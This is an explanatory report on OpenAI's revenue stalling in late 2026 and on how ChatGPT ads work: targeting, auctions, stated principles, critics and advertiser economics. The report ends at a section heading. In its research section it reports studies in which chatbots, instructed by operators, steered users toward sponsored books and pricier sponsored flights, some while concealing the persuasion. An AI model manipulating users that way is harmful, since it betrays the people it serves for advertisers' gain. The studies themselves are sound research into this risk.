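# OpenAI's advertising and cybersecurity businesses as its revenue growth stalled in December 2026

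## The December 2026 report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Consumers pay a monthly subscription for ChatGPT, and the cheapest plan, Go, cost $8 a month in the United States at launch. Companies pay for their employees' access. Software developers pay by use for the API, which lets their own programs send requests to OpenAI's models. More recently, OpenAI has begun to sell advertising, shown in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, and since May 2026 it has run a cybersecurity programme named Daybreak. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in November that most of the revenue now comes from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

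Late on Thursday, 3 December 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. OpenAI responded that week by pointing to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses, both still young. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune the next day, gave the main figures. OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations.

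OpenAI has not published the internal outlook, but if $50 billion is 20% below it, the outlook is roughly $62.5 billion (50 / 0.8). The gap is then about $12.5 billion of annualized revenue, or a little over $1 billion a month. Because these figures annualize the pace at the end of November, the gap does not mean that OpenAI's revenue for 2026 will be $12.5 billion short.

The estimate is somewhat uncertain. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, writes that the company was expecting "nearly 20% more" than $50 billion, which would put the outlook just under $60 billion and the gap just under $10 billion. Most other accounts use the wording "20% below", so $62.5 billion is the better reading of the outlook. The date of the target is also somewhat uncertain. 박 (2026), writing for the Korean outlet iNews24 in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, attributes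 the 20% to one of the Journal's sources and describes the target as the internal outlook for the quarter. If that was a target for the end of December, OpenAI still had a month to make up some of the shortfall.

Shares in AI companies fell on Friday, 4 December. CoreWeave, which supplies OpenAI with computing infrastructure, lost 12%. Nvidia lost about 8%, but other news may also have contributed to its fall. The news site Semafor had reported that the chipmaker would probably miss a deadline for a regulatory filing, and Nvidia's chief executive had just faced a US Senate hearing. It is unclear how much of the overall fall was due to the news about OpenAI.

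### What annualized revenue measures

Annualized revenue, or run rate, is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, and it is easy to mistake for the money earned over a year. Suppose a company takes in $100,000 in January and its monthly revenue rises by $100,000 each month, reaching $1.2 million in December. It earns $7.8 million over the year, but its December run rate is $14.4 million. If it then takes in $1.2 million every month of the next year, its run rate stays at $14.4 million, while its full-year revenue rises from $7.8 million to $14.4 million.

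Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, contrasts the two flat months with 50% growth between the second and third quarters. That percentage appears to describe revenue earned in each quarter. Bloomberg had reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. Annualized revenue grew even faster, with OpenAI telling investors that it rose 77% during the third quarter, and 107% in the enterprise business, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

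These numbers are consistent. A 77% rise to $50 billion implies a run rate of about $28 billion at the end of June. The midpoint is about $39 billion, and a quarter of that is $9.8 billion, close to the $10 billion that Bloomberg reported. If the run rate stays at $50 billion, OpenAI should take in about $12.5 billion between October and December, 25% more than in the third quarter. The Journal's report therefore means that revenue had stopped rising from month to month, not that fourth-quarter sales will be flat. If the monthly increases do not resume, quarterly sales will flatten in early 2027.

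All this assumes that the run rate fairly reflects current sales, and OpenAI's method makes that hard to judge. Landymore, drawing on the Journal, writes that OpenAI adds the money from active subscriptions in a given period to a projection, based on recent usage, of how much customers will use its products over a year. Deutscher quotes the second part as a "yearly projection of recent product usage". OpenAI declined to comment when Fortune asked how it calculates the figure, so this description rests on the Journal's reporting alone.

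The usage-based part of the annualized figure is the less reliable one. A developer who spends $10,000 on the API in a busy month could add $120,000 to the total, even if they spend nothing the next month. The size of this effect depends heavily on whether OpenAI projects from a day, a month or a quarter. A longer window smooths out such spikes but takes longer to reflect a rise or fall in revenue. OpenAI has not made the length of its window public.

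Revenue figures also depend on whose sales are counted, which had already caused an upset in October. In August the press had widely reported annualized revenue of $68 billion for OpenAI. Then the Financial Times reported on 8 October that the company had told prospective investors it was approaching $50 billion, and the Nasdaq index fell 1.25% that day. Wheatley writes that, according to an unnamed source, the $68 billion was a gross figure that included the revenue of OpenAI's partners, while the $50 billion was net. The source said OpenAI had used the gross figure to allow a closer comparison with its rival Anthropic's numbers.

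OpenAI therefore did not lose $18 billion of business between August and October. If anything, its net run rate was rising fast in those weeks. But the switch from gross to net changed OpenAI's headline number by more than the whole shortfall that the Journal reported in December. The two $50 billion figures, for the end of September and the end of November, do seem to have been calculated the same way, and the claim that growth stopped depends on that. A change of method between them could make rising sales look flat, or hide a fall. Nobody has reported such a change.

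### Why spending did not rise

The Journal's sources put much of the blame on GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, though retellings of the report differ on how much. Landymore attributes the stall "largely" to the model's disappointing debut, and News.at's German-language *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* (2026) is about as strong, while Forlini writes that the reception was "at least partially to blame". Forlini adds that several early testers publicly said they disliked the model. One of them "genuinely hated" certain aspects of it and did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, but strongly praised its ability to operate a computer. Such opinions matter because programmers are heavy users, and those who pay by use can move their work to a rival within days. However, these opinions come from only a few people and do not show how many customers left or held back.

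October may also not have gone as OpenAI had planned. *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫* (郑, 2026) relays a market report that the company had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release that month. The article also says that, after a series of safety incidents, OpenAI had paused any training, testing or other running of its frontier models that involved outside tools. If the internal outlook dated from before those decisions, it may have included sales from a model that never came out. This is a guess, but it would help explain why OpenAI missed its own forecast so soon after growing by 77% in three months.

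박 reports that neither individuals nor businesses raised their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped. A flat run rate is compatible with customers still paying what they had paid in September, though Deutscher speaks of "slowing demand". Business spending probably matters more than individual spending. If enterprise customers bring in at least half of a $50 billion run rate, and the run rate from them slightly more than doubled during the third quarter, they supplied roughly 60% or more of that quarter's increase. A pause in their spending growth alone would then remove most of OpenAI's growth.

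The remaining explanation is competition, more likely from Anthropic than from the two new models Forlini mentions. Anthropic has made deep inroads among business customers, and 박 recounts the Journal's observation that OpenAI had spent most of the year trying to catch up with it in programming and workplace tools. The models Forlini mentions are Google's Neon and Ergo, Amazon's first open model. Neon has gained market share according to data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. But Neon appeared in late November and Ergo in the first days of December, too late to have had much effect on a revenue figure that had been flat since the end of September.

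### Why OpenAI needs new income

OpenAI loses money, and its growth made the losses look manageable. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third, according to one of the people cited by 杨. This means the company lost $1.09 on each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50. But revenue rose from about $6.7 billion to $10 billion, so the adjusted loss still grew from about $10 billion to about $10.9 billion. The margin improved only because revenue grew faster than costs. Without the adjustments, the third-quarter operating loss was $13.5 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue for the quarter.

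OpenAI is in no immediate danger of running out of cash. It expects to burn $45 billion this year, The Information reported, and a source familiar with its finances told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At this year's pace, that would last almost three years. But 박 puts its contracts for computing power through the end of the decade at about $750 billion, fifteen times its current annualized revenue.

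Meanwhile, investors have become harder to persuade. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to $20 billion and has struggled to reach even that. News.at reports that it now seeks a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That is 25 times annualized revenue, and it would have been 20 times if the run rate had reached $62.5 billion. Such a price makes sense only to investors who expect sales to grow several times over, and OpenAI plans to ask the public to pay it when it lists its shares in 2027. Ahead of the listing, Brockman told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" is the company's north star, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). In finance, discounting for time means giving more weight to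 money that arrives sooner.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the Journal and Fortune separately, and the two answers overlap without being the same. In the statement to the Journal, which Landymore quotes, a spokesman said the company was still in the "very early stages" of realizing the economic potential of its technology. The spokesman then named two businesses. Advertising was "scaling rapidly", and OpenAI was "unlocking significant new commercial opportunities in areas like cybersecurity". (News.at has the company declining to comment to the Journal, but 박 quotes the same statement as Landymore, so the Austrian account is probably wrong on this point.)

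OpenAI repeated to Fortune the phrases about early stages and about advertising. It added that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business" and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, which is consistent with the 107% that investors had heard in the autumn. The enterprise figure is the only one from OpenAI in Forlini's account of the reply. It covers July to September, before the stall, so it does not rebut a report about October and November.

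OpenAI does not dispute the $50 billion figure, the two flat months or the gap with its own outlook in either answer as published. The closest thing to a rebuttal was a source's statement to CNBC that OpenAI "believes broader trend lines remain strong". Deutscher takes this to mean that the company expects growth to pick up again. That is a natural reading, but two months of data neither support nor refute that expectation.

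박 reports that OpenAI says its cash, more than $130 billion at the end of the third quarter, lets it plan for the long term. The company is preparing a new family of models for emerging markets such as cybersecurity. It also intends to expand advertising in ChatGPT, where annualized ad revenue has reached $3 billion. It gave no figure for cybersecurity.

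## The launch of ads in ChatGPT and what users were promised

ChatGPT Ads, OpenAI's advertising business, was less than ten months old when the company pointed to it in December 2026. Less than two years before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told an audience at Harvard University that he hated ads. He spoke in the university's Memorial Church (DT Next, *For whose sake*) on 1 May 2024 (Harvard Magazine, 2024). "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us," he said, as quoted by SmarterX. He said advertising had given the early internet a business model, but that it pulls a company's interests away from those of its users, and he found combining it with AI "uniquely unsettling".

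Altman later softened his position on ads. Search Engine Land, a trade site, quotes him as saying that OpenAI could probably make "some cool ad product" that would leave users better off, though he did not yet know what it would be. Money is the most likely reason for the change. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), a critical essay from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, links the change to internal documents, obtained by The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter alone came close to that, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

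### From one country to 89

OpenAI announced its plan for ads on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The same day, it brought the $8 Go subscription to the United States and said it would start testing ads there within weeks. The test began on 9 February with logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers. OpenAI later updated *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), its post announcing the start of the test, to add pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand (26 March) and in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea (7 May). By May, American advertisers could also reach people who use ChatGPT without logging in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

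The ads often started weeks or months after the announcements. *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries* (Rijo, 2026) gives the start dates for the UK, Japan, South Korea and India, and *OpenAI gains 2 Latin American markets for ChatGPT ads reaching 9 total* (PPC Land, 2026) gives the dates for Mexico and Brazil. OpenAI announced the larger expansions in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The totals up to August are sums of the separate launches.

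| Date in 2026 | Where ads started | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | United States | 1 |
| By early May | Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 4 |
| 6 June | United Kingdom | 5 |
| 22 June | Japan, South Korea | 7 |
| 17 August | Mexico, Brazil | 9 |
| Last week of August | 31 European countries, India | 41 |
| 23 September | Seven markets in Southeast Asia and Taiwan | 63 |
| 21 October | 26 countries, 14 of them in Latin America | 89 |

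On 31 August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI put the number of countries with ChatGPT ads at "over 40", which fits the 41 in the table. By OpenAI's count, the total was 89 on 21 October. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83, up from 63 in September, but this is probably an error, since 63 plus 26 is 89. The increase from 41 to 63 includes the seven markets in Asia and about 15 other countries, most of them probably in the Middle East and North Africa, where OpenAI opened self-service buying on 31 August.

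It is less clear what OpenAI counts as a country with ads. Rijo traced the September figure to a list of countries whose businesses may buy ads through Ads Manager, the self-service tool. Eligibility depends on where the buyer is incorporated, not where the audience lives. In the new Asian markets, local businesses could buy ads from the first day, and local users began to see them. Elsewhere, the countries where businesses can buy ads may not match those where users see them. Launch dates can also be inexact, since OpenAI described ads as launched in Brazil and Mexico on 11 August, six days before it announced that they were live there.

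OpenAI has not announced what share of its users see ads. It reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October, most of whom do not pay. The nearest figure comes from Colin Fleming, an OpenAI marketing executive, who said in August that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. With a billion users, that would be about 200 million people a week whose questions might interest an advertiser. Some of them pay for an ad-free plan or live where OpenAI sells no ads, and users who don't intend to buy anything may also see ads.

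### How OpenAI's system picks an ad

OpenAI illustrated the launch with the example of someone looking for recipes. In the image, ChatGPT gives tips for planning a potluck. A visibly separate card below the answer, marked as sponsored, shows a grocer's enchilada kit with its price and cooking time. In small print, OpenAI says that ads do not influence answers and that chats stay private.

OpenAI does not show ads to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education accounts, or to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be. It predicts age from signals such as how long the account has existed, the usual times of use and the general topics of conversation. OpenAI also keeps ads out of Temporary Chats and away from sensitive topics, including health, mental health and politics. Users under 18 could still see ads when logged out, because OpenAI has no account on which to base an age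 check, so it limits ads for all logged-out visitors to ones suitable for all audiences.

The system then looks for ads that suit the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, it considers the topic and intent of the chat, the ad's wording, the web page the ad links to, the advertiser's hints about when the ad would be relevant, and the user's general location and language. If the user has left personalization on, it may also use past chats, saved memories and the ads the user has clicked or hidden. The potluck host would probably see a grocery ad either way, but if the host told ChatGPT last month about giving up meat, personalization could bring up an ad for a vegetarian meal kit.

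In February OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers wanted the same spot, it would show the most relevant ad first. According to the later help page, the ranking also depends on advertisers' bids. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites OpenAI's documentation for a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", in which advertisers can bid for views or clicks.

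Such an auction usually multiplies each advertiser's bid by a relevance score, and the highest total wins. In an invented example, the grocer bids $3 per click with a relevance score of 0.9, for a total of 2.7, while a cookware shop bids $4 with a score of 0.5, for a total of 2.0. The grocer wins despite its lower bid and pays about $2.22 per click (2.0 / 0.9), just enough to match the shop's total. If the shop raises its bid to $6, its total becomes 3.0 and the less relevant ad wins. OpenAI has not published how heavily it weighs relevance, so outsiders cannot tell how often a higher bid beats a more relevant ad.

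According to OpenAI, the ad system runs separately from the chat model, and ChatGPT by default has no access to the ad shown under its answer. If a user asks whether an advertised enchilada kit is any good, ChatGPT cannot identify the kit until the user shares the ad through a menu. OpenAI says advertisers do not influence the answer ChatGPT then gives.

Users can hide or report an ad, see why it appeared, delete the data behind it (OpenAI may keep that data for up to 30 days) and turn personalization off. With personalization off, ads still appear, but the system chooses them using only the current conversation and basic context such as location. OpenAI did not offer personalized ads at first in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, probably because of stricter privacy law. Free users can remove ads by paying for Plus or Pro, or by choosing a free version with fewer messages a day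 and no image generation or deep research. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, can remove ads only by moving to a more expensive ad-free plan or by dropping back to Free and accepting the lower limits.

### The five principles and how far outsiders can check them

OpenAI published five principles about its own conduct with the January announcement and has repeated them since. Outsiders can check some of these promises much better than others.

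The first, mission alignment, is that OpenAI pursues advertising to make AI more accessible. Anyone can track the free tier's message limits and features and the price of Go to see whether they improve as ad revenue grows. But they might also improve because computing gets cheaper, and OpenAI has not committed any particular share of its ad revenue to free access.

The promise that matters most to users is answer independence, which means that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are always clearly labeled. Anyone can see the label. Researchers could test whether ads influence the answers by asking the same shopping questions from many accounts, half with ads and half without, and counting how often ChatGPT recommends a company that advertises. They would need to repeat the questions many times because ChatGPT's answers vary from one run to the next.

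Audits of this kind are practical. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes how Emma Lurie and three colleagues built 91 simulated accounts, representing users of different incomes and ethnic groups, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about 40 per account. They were studying the ads, but the same method could compare answers. However, if OpenAI trained its models in a way that favoured advertisers in general, accounts with and without ads would get answers from the same altered model, and the comparison would find no difference.

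OpenAI promises to keep chats private from advertisers and never to sell them user data. Advertisers can confirm that their reports contain only totals, such as views and clicks, and security researchers can examine what a browser sends when someone clicks an ad. Neither group can inspect how OpenAI handles chats internally, including when it uses them to pick ads. A click can also hint at what a chat was about, even if OpenAI shares no data. For example, a grocer that runs one ad only for people planning dinner parties can guess what visitors from that ad were discussing.

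Choice and control is the easiest principle to check because any user can change the settings and see what happens, although users cannot verify that OpenAI deletes the ad data. OpenAI also says it will "always" offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid tier without them, but it does not say what that tier will cost. Rijo noticed that OpenAI's September announcement named only Plus, Pro and Enterprise as ad-free, while earlier lists had included Business and Education. OpenAI's help page still lists all five, so the omission probably does not reflect a change in policy.

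Under the last principle, long-term value, OpenAI says that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. This is nearly impossible to check from outside because only internal targets could confirm it, and the little evidence that has become public is mixed. OpenAI called the protection of trust "our North Star" in its August post, but Brockman described the north star as "time-discounted revenue" in his memo to staff. The two goals can be compatible if trust keeps people paying for years. But lost trust may take years to reduce sales, and a time-discounted target gives less weight to later losses, which makes them easier to neglect.

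### Objections from a rival and from inside OpenAI

The best-known attack came from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. On 4 February it released four commercials, two of them for the Super Bowl the following Sunday, which was the day before OpenAI's test began. They show intimate conversations with a chatbot that suddenly turn into advertising, and end with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." eWeek's *Anthropic Just Dropped a Super Bowl Attack Ad on OpenAI* summarizes an accompanying essay, in which Anthropic argued that an assistant with ads has two goals that can conflict, such as finding out why someone sleeps badly and steering them toward a mattress ad.

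Altman found the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest". He wrote that OpenAI's principles rule out exactly what they depict, and that users would reject it anyway. In the same reply, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*, he defended ads as a way to pay for free access, saying that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than people in the United States use Claude. OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control," according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026).

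Altman is right about the format, since OpenAI puts its ads under the answer and nothing in its published design lets an advertiser speak through ChatGPT's reply. But Anthropic's argument about two goals does not depend on the format. A company that sells ads benefits when people have more conversations that advertisers want to appear beside, even if every ad is labeled. Refusing ads also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic has far fewer free users to pay for. Still, its pledge is broad, ruling out sponsored links beside Claude's conversations, advertisers' influence on its answers, and unsolicited product placement within them.

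Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned on 9 February, the day the test started. She explained why in a guest essay for The New York Times, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) recounts. She worries that people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior agenda, and that OpenAI now has a reason to use that record to influence what they buy. She does not think ads are wrong in themselves and accepts that models are expensive to run.

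She expected the first ads to follow the principles but worried about later versions, because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She compared it to Facebook, which in its early years promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and later abandoned both. OpenAI's first ads looked much as promised, as she expected, so they are not evidence against her. The promise to keep chats from advertisers doesn't address her concern either, which is about what OpenAI itself does with them.

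OpenAI's changes since February support her prediction only a little. The company has added bids to the ranking, extended ads to people who are not logged in and begun testing ads that appear while ChatGPT makes an image. In September it also started testing sponsored agents, run on behalf of businesses, with some American advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026). Each step gives advertising more room in the product, but none clearly breaks any of the five principles. The current version of the principles is also more generous in one respect, because it promises a free way to avoid ads as well as a paid one.

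Hitzig also rejects the choice Altman presents between ads and no free access. She argues that a company could use profits from one group of customers to pay for another, accept binding outside oversight of how it uses personal data, or put the data under a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to its users. OpenAI's subscribers and business customers already help pay for free use, but its operating loss is larger than its revenue, so it has no overall profit to use this way. Outside oversight would cost much less than such a subsidy and answer more of her objection.

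### What OpenAI measured and what researchers have found

On 26 March, just over six weeks into the US test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low rates of ad dismissal and improving relevance. It gave these results as its reason for expanding abroad. In August it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". It published no numbers on either occasion, and did not say what the trust questions were, how many people answered them, whether it compared users who saw ads with similar users who did not, or how small a change it could have detected.

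OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it could withhold ads from a random group and detect even a slight loss of trust among those who see them. It may have done so. The dismissal rate is weaker evidence, because people who scroll past an ad or never notice it do not dismiss it. A low rate could mean that users welcome the ads or that they ignore them.

Most independent experiments have tested ads more intrusive than OpenAI's. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers, based on a profile of the user's interests and personality. They assigned 179 people to a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or ads with a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants did not notice any ads. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. With the disclosure,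 they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that looks only at satisfaction scores could therefore conclude that it should hide its ads.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants tried to name the books the system had favoured. The last column gives their accuracy, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

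| How the system promoted the books | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

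The position of the sponsored books had little effect on its own. The effect was large when the chatbot promoted them, and labels hardly weakened it, as the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Participants were about equally willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, whichever system they had used. When they learned which books were sponsored, that willingness fell by about five percentage points in the three groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

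ChatGPT's ads are closest to the second row, except that they are labelled and sit outside the answer. The 61% figure therefore suggests what could happen if answer independence failed, rather than describing what OpenAI sells now. The promise of clear labels would then offer little protection. Operators can make models behave this way. In one study, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle instruction from the operator. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up that study and also tests defences for users. The most effective prompt cut sponsored recommendations to zero in the two OpenAI models.

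Surveys that ask people what they noticed can be unreliable. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on persuasive chatbots, not ads. In it, 79% of the people who had seen a notice about the chatbot's intent remembered it, but 29.5% of a control group reported seeing a label identifying the chatbot as AI when there had been none. If people misremember ads in the same way, some of those who said they noticed one in earlier studies were guessing.

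People's views of ads depend a good deal on the alternative. In a small survey conducted in April 2025 for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 31 of 48 people called ads inserted into chatbot answers unacceptable, and two called them acceptable. When *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) compared advertising with a subscription, people who used ChatGPT for free preferred the version with ads, while those who already paid preferred to keep paying.

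## What advertisers buy in ChatGPT and what results they get

Few businesses could afford to advertise in ChatGPT at first. PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self-serve expands* (2026) puts the pilot's minimum commitment at $200,000 to $250,000. OpenAI's own sales staff ran the pilot, which grew to about 600 advertisers. OpenAI charged around $60 per thousand views, according to Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads*.

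OpenAI's minimum spend fell to $50,000 in April and disappeared in May. On 5 May, OpenAI introduced Ads Manager, which lets businesses buy ads without a salesperson (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). OpenAI was also selling ads through big advertising agencies, such as WPP and Publicis, and through technology companies that place ads for their clients. Some of these partners had their own minimums. According to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), StackAdapt cut its minimum from $50,000 to nothing in May, and Criteo cut its minimum from $50,000 to $10,000 in June.

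By the end of August OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers. It said small and medium-sized businesses made up a "material share" of the ad business, but gave no percentage. An American business can now start with a budget of $25 a day, so a week's trial costs at most $175, less than a thousandth of the original minimum.

### Setting up a campaign

An American running-shoe shop that wanted to try ChatGPT ads would open an account in Ads Manager, enter its business details and a credit card, and go through OpenAI's verification. Some new accounts can advertise only in their home country until OpenAI has approved their identity and they have spent a certain amount there.

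OpenAI's *Ad policies* limit early ads mainly to consumer businesses in areas such as household goods, local services, travel and education. OpenAI rejects ads for dating, alcohol, gambling and politics, and accepts financial, legal and healthcare advertisers only with prior approval.

The shop then chooses an aim for its campaign. OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* lists three: views, clicks and conversions. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants from a visitor, such as a purchase or a sign-up. The shop also sets a total or daily budget. The daily budget is an average over the week, so a shop that chooses $25 may pay $50 on a busy day, but never more than $175 in a week.

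Next, the shop supplies a headline, a short description, a picture and a link to its website. It can also add context hints, which describe when the ad would be useful. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* recommends "cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K" over "running shoes". On Google, the shop could bid on the search term "running shoes". Context hints give the shop less control because they only help OpenAI's system judge relevance and do not guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular conversation.

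A shop with hundreds of products can connect a product feed, a file that lists its catalogue, and build a campaign from it instead of writing an ad for each product. It can also upload customers' email addresses or phone numbers as a custom audience and show the ad only to those people, exclude them, or bid more to reach them.

OpenAI reviews each ad, usually within minutes, according to its *Overview* for developers. New advertisers' ads may start running sooner than they expect, because an ad made during sign-up can go live as soon as it passes review, and the first campaign may not offer a choice of start date until after publication.

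### Bidding and paying

If the shop's goal is clicks, it bids the most it will pay for one. OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5. The auction sets the actual price, which can be lower than the bid. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that different advertisers pay from $3 to $22 per click, and that OpenAI has published no benchmarks to explain the gap.

Paying by the click protects advertisers when few people click their ads. At the launch price of $60 per thousand views, an ad that 0.7% of viewers clicked cost about $8.57 per click (60 / 7), and an ad with half that click rate cost twice as much per click. With a fixed price per click, OpenAI earns nothing from views without clicks, which gives it a reason to show ads that people will click.

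OpenAI added bidding for conversions in the summer. MediaPost's *OpenAI Betas Conversion Campaigns* dates the first release to early June, and TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Geo Exclusions, and Bulk API to ChatGPT Ads* (2026) describes a wider one in July. A shop now states the most it would bid for a purchase, say $40, and OpenAI's system turns that into a bid in each auction by predicting how likely the person is to buy. The natural way to do this is to multiply the shop's maximum by the predicted chance of a purchase. The system would then bid 80 cents per click for someone with a 2% chance of buying after a click, and $2 for someone with a 5% chance.

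However, the shop still pays for clicks or views, not purchases. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* states this explicitly, although eMarketer's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) describes ads that cost money only if they bring verifiable results. If the system predicts that 2% of clickers will buy and only 0.5% do, the shop pays $160 per sale rather than $40. By the end of August, most campaigns used bidding for clicks or outcomes.

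OpenAI charges an advertiser's card after the ads have run. It might charge a new account each time the account owes $25, with any remainder due at the end of the month. This threshold can rise as payments go through. OpenAI's *Billing & Payment* says that lower sales than expected are not grounds for a refund on their own.

### Finding out what the ad achieved

Ads Manager shows the shop how many people saw and clicked its ad and what the ad cost. To learn about sales, the shop has to send purchase data to OpenAI. It can install the Pixel, code on its web pages that reports purchases from the buyer's browser, or use the Conversions API to report them from its own server. OpenAI matches the purchases to ads and gives the shop totals.

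The totals depend on which sales OpenAI credits to an ad. The cautious method counts only people who clicked and then bought. OpenAI can also count view-through conversions, where someone sees the ad, doesn't click, and buys later. This includes a runner who remembers the shop's name a few days later, but also regular customers who would have bought anyway.

Even the cautious method can't separate sales the ad caused from sales that would have happened without it. The shop could estimate the difference by advertising in a randomly chosen half of its cities and comparing total sales there with sales in the other half. Ads Manager allows this test for most campaigns because they can target individual cities, but a shop spending $25 a day would sell too few extra shoes for the test to detect.

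### What a threefold return would take

Suppose the shop spends $2,000 and pays $4 per click, which brings 500 visitors. If 1% of them buy a $120 pair of shoes, the shop makes five sales worth $600. Its return on ad spend is 0.3 (600 / 2,000), or 30 cents of sales for each dollar of advertising. The budget itself makes no difference to this ratio:

Return on ad spend = purchase rate × order value / price per click

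In August OpenAI cited an online retailer that had achieved a return of 3 across its campaigns over 28 days. To match that at $4 per click, the shoe shop would need $12 of sales from each click. That would take a purchase rate of 10% instead of 1%, or an average order of $1,200 instead of $120. If neither changed, clicks would have to cost 40 cents. The shop could also combine smaller improvements, such as a 3% purchase rate, $200 orders and $2 clicks.

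A return of 3 isn't always very profitable. If the shop pays its supplier 60% of the price of each pair, $6,000 of sales leaves it $2,400, or $400 after the $2,000 cost of the ads. It would break even at a return of 2.5. A shop whose new customers come back every year could accept a lower return.

OpenAI's figure for the retailer may well be accurate, but OpenAI chose this example from tens of thousands of advertisers. With that many, some would reach a return of 3 even if most lost money. OpenAI also did not disclose the retailer's name, how much it spent, or whether the sales included purchases by people who never clicked the ad.

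OpenAI's other example came from a technology partner, which reported that more than 80% of the traffic from ChatGPT ads was from new customers. New customers are valuable to a shop trying to grow, but traffic means visits, and new visitors may not buy anything. Advertisers can also use a custom audience to keep ads away from existing customers, which by itself raises the share of new ones. The figure means little without knowing how many of the same companies' visitors from Google or Instagram are new.

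### What agencies reported in August

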